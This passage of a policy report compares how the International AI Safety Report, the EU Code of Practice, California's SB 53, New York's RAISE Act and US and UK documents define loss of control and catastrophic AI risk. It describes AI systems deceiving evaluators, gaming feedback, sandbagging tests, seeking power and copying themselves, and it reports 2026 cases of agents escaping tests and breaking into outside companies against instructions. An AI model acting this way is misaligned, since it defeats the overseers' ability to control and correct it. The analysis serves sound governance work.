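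A footnote in the report separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important decisions. The passive kind resembles the gradual handover of power that Zvi Mowshowitz thought Gladstone had left out. Bengio and colleagues refer readers to the autonomy section for similar scenarios, but most of that section is about individual users, and they call the wider social effects "highly speculative". The section doesn't fully assess a gradual handover. None of the report's eight headings covers weaponised robots, one of Gladstone's six examples.

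### Three conditions for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes a test environment and operates uncontrolled for a weekend would not qualify if staff could shut it down at modest cost. The definition does not require extinction, although some experts consider that outcome plausible.

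For such a scenario to occur, a system would first need sufficient capabilities. The 2026 edition lists seven:

- acting as an agent over long tasks
- deception
- inferring what people believe and want
- situational awareness, which includes recognising a test
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- copying itself or adapting to new conditions

Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough. A system would probably need to use several of them together, over a long period and against people trying to stop it.

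The system would also need a propensity to use these capabilities harmfully. Someone could direct it to do so, but the more common concern is misalignment. This can arise when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback, as in the coin experiment that Gladstone cited.

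The last condition is an environment that gives the system an opportunity. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, while an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to rent more machines or send its own weights elsewhere. All three conditions have to hold, so limiting permissions can reduce the risk even if nobody knows how to measure a system's propensities. But fewer permissions also make a system less useful, and competition gives companies a reason to loosen the limits.

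Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require. Agents in 2025 lost track of long tasks, for example, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But models are increasingly able to recognise tests, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. This weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it, because agents also failed at long tasks in ordinary use, outside any test.

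In an interview before the launch, Bengio emphasized the change more than the limits. He told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*), and he pointed to early empirical evidence of deception and cheating.

### The evidence dilemma and the wording of confidence

The "evidence dilemma" arises because AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful. If it waits for firm evidence, the damage may occur before it acts. The January 2025 edition by Bengio adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time.

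More research alone would not end the dilemma, because companies keep much of what they know about their models private, and those that delay a release for more testing can lose customers to less cautious rivals. One way to soften it is to agree in advance which warning signs will trigger which safeguards. The UN's scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

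Three phrases in the 2026 edition show how differently the writers express uncertainty. The executive summary attaches no percentage to any of them.

The summary says real-world manipulation with AI is "documented but not yet widespread". The corresponding chapter reports only limited systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or effective. The summary may well be right, but covert manipulation is hard to detect, so limited evidence doesn't establish that it is not widespread. The chapter's version is therefore safer to quote.

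Several companies "could not exclude" the possibility that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, which reflects the limits of their tests. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that its Claude Opus 4 model crossed the danger threshold. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could not show that further testing would leave the model below the threshold. News stories that treat this decision as proof that the model could help a novice build a weapon overstate the evidence.

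The statement that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control is the firmest of the three. It is also the most likely to go out of date, because it does not cover later systems.

### What changed from the January 2025 edition

The 2025 edition listed thirteen risks in the same three categories. The later edition keeps seven of them, some under new names, and adds a heading for autonomy.

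- **Malicious use:** all four risks remain. "Manipulation of public opinion" became "influence and manipulation", which also covers private conversations with a chatbot.
- **Malfunctions:** reliability and loss of control remain, and bias is gone.
- **Systemic risks:** only labour markets remain from the original six. Privacy, copyright, environmental damage, the global divide in AI research, and market concentration no longer have sections of their own.

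The 2025 edition treated dependence on a few AI models as a systemic risk because one fault could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. The 2026 edition discusses this dependence as an obstacle to risk management. It also moves open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management.

The two Key Updates did not use the three categories. The first, in October 2025, covered biological risk, cyber risk, AI companions, labour markets, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. Companions had their own heading but became part of the autonomy section four months later. The Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards. It reported that attackers given ten attempts could still use hidden or misleading instructions to get past models' defences about half the time.

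Bengio and colleagues say they shortened the list after extensive consultation to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that a careful synthesis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the broader effects. The drawback is that the report dropped some well-supported harms, including biased outputs and privacy violations, which Bengio had listed in January 2025 among those "already well established". Their omission a year later reflects the new scope and doesn't mean they had become less serious.

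*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls the first edition's main conclusions comprehensive and informative but criticises its focus on technical ways to reduce risk. It also argues that reliability is not the same as safety. A companion app can work as its developer intended and still leave a lonely user more isolated. The first edition stated that it covered only technical methods. The second partly addresses the objection with sections on institutions, commercial incentives and society's ability to recover from harm, and it covers the effects of companion apps under autonomy. It still defines reliability as working the way the developer or user intended, so the distinction between reliability and safety remains important.

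A full assessment of AI's benefits is outside the scope of both editions. Bengio said so in 2025 and added that sound policy has to weigh benefits as well as risks. The report can therefore help a government understand a danger, but not decide whether a restriction would do more good than harm.

### After the December 2025 cutoff

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and no update to it appears to have followed. *Second key update* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry last revised on 1 June 2026, lists only the two updates from autumn 2025.

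The US government later asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

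These incidents do not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because the companies could still intervene. But the evidence for that risk now includes real incidents as well as laboratory tests. The incidents also make the 2026 edition's account of autonomous hacking out of date. In that account, AI systems probed networks on their own only in laboratories, and real attacks still needed people to make the critical decisions.

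## The EU Code of Practice: four risks that must always be assessed

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must assess their most capable models for four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chapter's chairs, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the two documents is not independent.

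### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The chapter covers systemic risks, which the AI Act defines in three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

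Unlike several US laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Its scope also changes as the technology advances. A capability that only the best models had in 2024 may be common by 2027, and the risk could then fall outside the definition even if it is no smaller.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also uses computing power as a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Gladstone's table of thresholds used the same figure to mark models too dangerous to develop for now, whereas in EU law it only triggers duties. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities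 pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The threshold may soon cover far more models than the drafters had in mind. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs say they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of capability. The July 2026 text of the Act still has the original figure.

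Companies above the threshold must by law evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. The chapter turns these four duties into ten commitments. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but it gives a company a clearer and probably cheaper way to comply than devising its own. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit when it describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance.

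### The four definitions

| Specified risk | Core of the definition | What the definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Much lower barriers for malicious actors, or much greater potential impact, at any stage from design to use |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possible origins, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking |
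| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Much lower barriers or greater impact, for example through automated discovery of software flaws |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Much stronger persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially over several exchanges or when people can't detect it |

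The CBRN and cyber definitions both depend on uplift, but neither specifies a baseline. A company will find more uplift if it compares its model with a search engine than with a rival's chatbot already on the market. The CBRN entry also includes accidents, so it covers a well-meaning researcher who follows bad advice and releases a pathogen, a case that most classifications of misuse would leave out.

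The Code has no entry for weaponised robots, although it lists the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of risk. The AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

### Who has to be manipulated, and how

The definition of harmful manipulation covers only the targeting of large populations, such as the voters in a referendum, or high-stakes decision-makers, such as a minister or perhaps an engineer in charge of a power grid. It doesn't cover a chatbot that talks one lonely user into handing over their savings, though it might if the chatbot did this to a million users. The Code doesn't specify how large a population must be or which decisions are high-stakes.

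The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. Persuasion can consist entirely of honest argument, so the phrase "strategic distortion" has to distinguish a harmful campaign from an effective one. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the model intends to. It has no entry for manipulation, persuasion or distortion. If a model changed many people's minds about a tax by using accurate facts selected to suit each listener, one company could reasonably treat this as harmful manipulation and another as good campaigning.

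The Code is also unclear about who must be doing the manipulating. "Enabling" suggests a person who uses the model as a tool, such as a propagandist. But the list of model propensities includes a tendency to manipulate or deceive, which suggests that a model could manipulate people without anyone directing it. A careful company would write scenarios for both cases.

### Power-seeking as a source of loss of control

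A company's model falls under loss of control if people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it *or* shut it down, so losing one of the three is enough. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a narrower definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. If staff spent a weekend unable to stop an agent, the incident could meet the Code's definition but not the report's. In cases of doubt, however, companies must read the Code's definitions in light of the likelihood and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a weekend with little damage would probably not qualify.

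The Code lists power-seeking as something that may lead to loss of control, alongside misalignment, self-improvement and resistance to changed goals, but not as one of the four risks. Power-seeking also appears in the list of propensities, in the same item as "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to goal modification. The glossary doesn't define it, so a company has to treat power-seeking as a possible cause and decide for itself what behaviour would count.

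This matters when the company sets its danger levels, because it must base them on capabilities and may leave out propensities. Levels based only on capabilities would rank a model that could easily obtain extra permissions but has never tried as more dangerous than one that often tries but lacks the skill to succeed. That ranking may be right, but the company would learn little from it about whether a more capable successor to the less skilled model would keep trying.

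### The assessment procedure

A company first writes a framework that describes levels of danger, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, and the safeguards for each. It must fully assess a model at least before releasing it in the EU, and again after certain changes. During development, it need only run lighter tests at chosen trigger points.

When identifying risks, the company must always include the four specified ones. It must also look for others, drawing on examples that include privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. To find possible sources of risk, it consults lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 deployment conditions, such as the level of human oversight. These lists are not exhaustive.

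For each risk, the company writes scenarios describing how harm could occur. These scenarios determine what to test and whom the testers should imitate.

Evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities at least as skillfully as the attackers in the scenarios would, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company must normally have independent outsiders run evaluations too, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model released before July 2025 can serve as that reference without having gone through the procedure, if the company knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The company combines the test results with incident records, forecasts and other information to estimate how likely and how severe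 the harm would be.

The company compares the assessed risk with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later improves or safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

If a risk is too high, the company can filter outputs, restrict access, retrain the model or withhold it. It then has to identify risks again, because a new safeguard can change how people use the model. After release, the company monitors use and gives outside evaluators access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards.

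The weakest point is the decision, because companies choose their own tiers and, as CSET notes, may tolerate more risk than other people would. CSET responds that a company has to set the tiers in advance, so it can't relax them when a release date approaches. This is only partly reassuring, since a company can revise its framework as long as it records how and why. The public may find it hard to notice a revision, because companies need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

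### An invented model and a referendum

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Everything in this example is invented, including the numbers.

The company's list includes harmful manipulation from the start. Staff note the model's skill at persuasion (a capability), its tendency to agree with users before steering them (a propensity), and its memory and its expected 40 million European users (deployment conditions). They write two scenarios. In one, a campaign group runs thousands of fake accounts before a referendum. In the other, a foreign agency uses the model to win an energy minister's trust over several months.

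For the referendum, the company recruits 3,000 volunteers. Some discuss a local policy with the model and others with trained human campaigners. The testers use a version without safeguards, because a determined group might remove them. The model shifts opinions 1.5 times as far as the campaigners do when it has no memory, and 1.8 times as far when it does.

The company's framework sets the next tier at 2.0. Because its testers may have missed the most persuasive prompts, the company subtracts a safety margin of 0.3 and treats any score above 1.7 as unacceptable. The model exceeds that limit only when it has memory. The company disables memory in political conversations, limits how many accounts one customer can run, and repeats the assessment. Testers who try to restore the memory by pasting in notes from old conversations reach only 1.6, and the company releases the model.

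The test of the minister scenario is much weaker. No minister will volunteer to be manipulated for months, so the company uses a role-play with retired officials and adds expert judgement. Even the referendum figures show only that volunteers changed their stated opinions after a conversation, not that the model could change a referendum's result. A competitor that had set its tier at 3.0 could have released the same model with memory switched on.

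### The Act's separate ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices, whether or not a company has signed the Code. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes two prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

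Unlike the Code, the ban applies to AI systems of any size, including a simple app built on a small model, and it can protect a single person. The lonely user who loses their savings might have a case under Article 5, even though the Code's definition of harmful manipulation leaves them out. But the ban covers only practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, while under the Code providers assess what a model could enable before anyone has used it that way.

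Companies can't escape the first prohibition just by denying bad intentions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the ban covers practices with manipulation as their "objective or effect". An app tuned only to keep people talking could therefore fall under the ban if it distorts their behaviour and the other conditions hold.

The list of prohibited practices has since grown to include, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Code mentions both kinds of material only as examples of risks that companies should consider.

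### How six risks became four

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: versions of the present four, automated AI research, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were compulsory. The final text keeps automated research as a possible source of loss of control. Discrimination moved to the longer list of risks for companies to consider.

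The drafters also cut the number of commitments for the most capable models, from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final chapter. The third draft had already replaced performance indicators with reporting duties.

Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The European Commission's earlier explanation of the law, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gave them some support because it included "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" among its examples of systemic risk, alongside weapons development and loss of control.

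The best argument for leaving discrimination off the list is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even a crude hiring tool can discriminate against thousands of applicants. That is a reasonable case for treating discrimination under other laws, but it also counts against listing harmful manipulation, because propagandists ran fake accounts long before frontier AI. Manipulation belongs on the list only if better models make it substantially worse, and the evidence for that is less settled than the evidence that discrimination causes harm. Under the final text, companies must still consider risks to rights, but they can conclude that a model poses no systemic risk of that kind, a choice they don't have with the four mandatory risks.

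AI companies disagreed about manipulation too. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and other measures. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered CBRN and cyber misuse. The framework's parts on misalignment and automated AI research cover much of what the Code calls loss of control, so the revised version is close to the EU's four categories. Google made the change shortly after signing the Code, though it may have had other reasons.

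### Who signed, and enforcement since August 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to show compliance with the Act some other way.

The legal duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

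The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*: how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

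Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests for information. The Commission was investigating the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests are not a finding that either company broke the law.

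The Act may not apply, because the agents escaped during tests and, Constantin reports, lawyers think its research exemption covers testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Virkkunen has called the rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Code's signatories agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

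The Code is also a poor fit for these incidents. It calls for running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, but mainly to stop them from copying out their own weights. An agent that leaves its sandbox to break into another company instead poses risks of loss of control and cyber offence, and the Code requires a full assessment of those risks only before release.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies submit. The chairs of the chapter backed a proposal for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before enforcement began.

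## US laws that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

Unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a death toll and a sum of money. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York has since adopted the same wording. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI.

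### California's definition

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's line. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the company's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must materially contribute to the harm. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
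- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk has to meet both the harm threshold and one of these conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly lists the threshold and the three conditions as four alternatives. Under that reading, any expert help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, however little harm it was likely to cause.

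Meeting either harm threshold is enough, but harms that fall short of both can't be added together. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, while 51 serious injuries are enough without any deaths or damage. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't.

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute. It also excludes information already available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models. A company can therefore cite a public textbook as an existing source, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. This exclusion sets a baseline for measuring uplift, which the EU Code lacks.

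The definition doesn't mention weaponised robots by name, but a drone swarm that killed 60 people with no meaningful human oversight could qualify, because the killings would be murder if a person had committed them. The federal exclusion would apply if the swarm belonged to the US military and its use was lawful.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

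The casualty threshold is a legislative choice, not a scientific boundary, and it changed during drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill put it at more than 100 people, but by September 2025 the Assembly was describing a threshold of more than 50.

### New York's matching text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different standard, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect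 on 1 January 2027.

The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, with the same three conditions, exclusions and rule about shares. It also has the same list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The main differences are in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and help pay for a new office that administers the law.

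### Three cases

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write ransomware and causes $800 million in losses at a chain of hospitals. The loss is $200 million too small, so the attack wouldn't meet the harm threshold unless more than 50 people also died or were seriously injured. Even an $8 billion attack would fall outside the definition, because people directed it. The definition covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful oversight, and it covers help given to people only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

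If an AI agent chose the targets and ran the attack alone, the condition would be met, and whether the attack qualified would depend on the dollar amount. A $5 billion fall in the hospital chain's share price would not add to the $800 million. A repeat attack a month later would bring the total to $1.6 billion, but neither state defines "single incident", so lawyers could argue over whether the two attacks were one incident.

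The definition also concerns risk, so a company has to judge the potential harm in advance. If the developer could have foreseen a $2 billion loss from such an agent, its framework should have addressed that risk, even though the actual attack cost less.

Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server and runs there for three days without causing casualties or damage. The escape meets one of the three conditions, evading control, but falls far below the harm threshold. It would reveal a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably have led to harm on the required scale.

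The company has to report the escape only if it fits the list of critical safety incidents. The list includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can be reportable without any injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that left through an unsecured port would therefore probably not qualify, though one that falsified its logs to get out might.

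After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in the same article that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto his stricter bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now wanted a stronger version.

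Suppose a model runs thousands of fake accounts that swing an election by changing 200,000 votes where the margin is 50,000. Nobody dies and no property is lost, so the campaign doesn't meet the harm threshold. It doesn't meet the conduct requirement either, because persuading voters is not a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. If the model had escaped its user and run the campaign on its own initiative, it would meet the condition about evading control but still not the harm threshold. In the EU, by contrast, harmful manipulation of large populations is one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess.

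### Harm to civilisation

The federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no number but sets a far higher bar, requiring significant harm or a setback to human civilisation at the global scale. An incident with 51 deaths would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall far short of the Act's definition. The difference makes sense because SB 53 sets out which dangers companies must manage, while the Act only ordered an assessment, which RAND (2024) describes as covering the next 30 years.

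The assessment by Willis and colleagues treats AI both as a hazard in itself and as something that could worsen other hazards. Its AI chapter covers nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the disruption of social, economic and governing systems, and "global human disempowerment". It also discusses errors that are hard to detect and attacks on AI systems. Unlike the state definitions, the assessment therefore includes political harm if it is large enough.

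Researchers can study past pandemics, but they can't learn from them how much AI would add to the danger. Disempowerment has no precedent. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on AI. A RAND newsletter from October 2024 reports that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. That finding covers all six hazards in the assessment, so it isn't an estimate for AI.

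### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*.

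The bill lists "adverse AI incidents" without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The text from the U.S. Congress includes loss-of-control scenarios, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will weaponise AI, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators or hiding capabilities. Of the laws and bills discussed here, this one comes closest to naming the behaviour that worries researchers who study power-seeking AI.

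The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, but its central idea had also appeared in a Senate Republican draft from March. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, that draft contained an Energy Department programme with the same name and a similar purpose.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The White House then asked Congress for a single national standard.

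In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could displace all three states' frontier laws. The legal research group LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

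Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. One of its stated aims is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of conditions, so an attack that people direct could qualify. It also makes loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

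| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang's $800 million cyberattack | Doesn't count: loss too small, and people directed it | Doesn't count: loss too small | Counts if it threatened critical infrastructure |
| Agent escapes and harms nobody | Reportable only under the deception clause | Reportable as loss of control | Counts as a loss-of-control scenario |
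| Campaign swings an election | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Arguable, as an erosion of civil liberties |

The FRONTIER bill would also require the largest developers to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Nobody can yet calculate those probabilities reliably, so the outside assessors who check compliance would have to rely heavily on judgement.

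Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators had drafted their own bill, which would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California's SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so its definition of catastrophe could lose its force without being repealed.

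### The case for numbers and the case against

When the law sets a fixed number, companies can't choose their own definition of catastrophe. The EU Code allows two companies to set very different levels of acceptable risk. Companies still choose their own capability thresholds under SB 53, but those thresholds must address the same harm, so outsiders can compare their frameworks. A high number also excludes routine product faults, which may have helped SB 53 pass. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones became law.

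The death and dollar thresholds specify how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. A company that sees a one-in-10,000 chance of 60 deaths must therefore decide for itself whether the risk is "material".

The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up slowly or is spread thinly across many people. If a chatbot's medical advice killed one person a week, it would kill 104 people in two years without any incident having more than one victim. If AI agents acting alone cheated a million people out of $1,500 each, the total would be $1.5 billion. Theft by deception is on California's list, but if every fraud is a separate incident, the largest loss from any one incident is $1,500. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the definition of catastrophic risk isn't part of that review.

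Defenders of a narrow law can answer that other laws already deal with fraud, unsafe products and election interference. This is a good reason to leave some harms out of SB 53, but it is a weaker defence of the reporting rules, because the law exists largely to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma and lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. If developers must report a loss of control only once someone is hurt, the state will miss incidents that hurt no one but could have served as warnings.

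The FRONTIER bill deals with this by keeping the high thresholds for the risks companies must manage and dropping the injury requirement from what they must report. But changing the thresholds would not cover a stolen election. To cover one, legislators would have to name political harm explicitly, as the EU did, and accept disputes over what counts as manipulation.

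## British assessments: from the 2023 summit papers to loss of control as a national risk

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, but according to Rough, the government had not legislated for them by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them. The official British view of catastrophic AI risk is therefore spread across summit papers, a research agenda, ministers' written answers, press releases and a letter to the Prime Minister.

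### The October 2023 papers

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government published several papers on frontier AI. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms as risks for the summit to discuss. The *International AI Safety Report* later used a similar division, but it placed loss of control under malfunctions and replaced societal harms with systemic risks. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of eight experts who commented on the summit's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which does not represent government policy or the reviewers' views.

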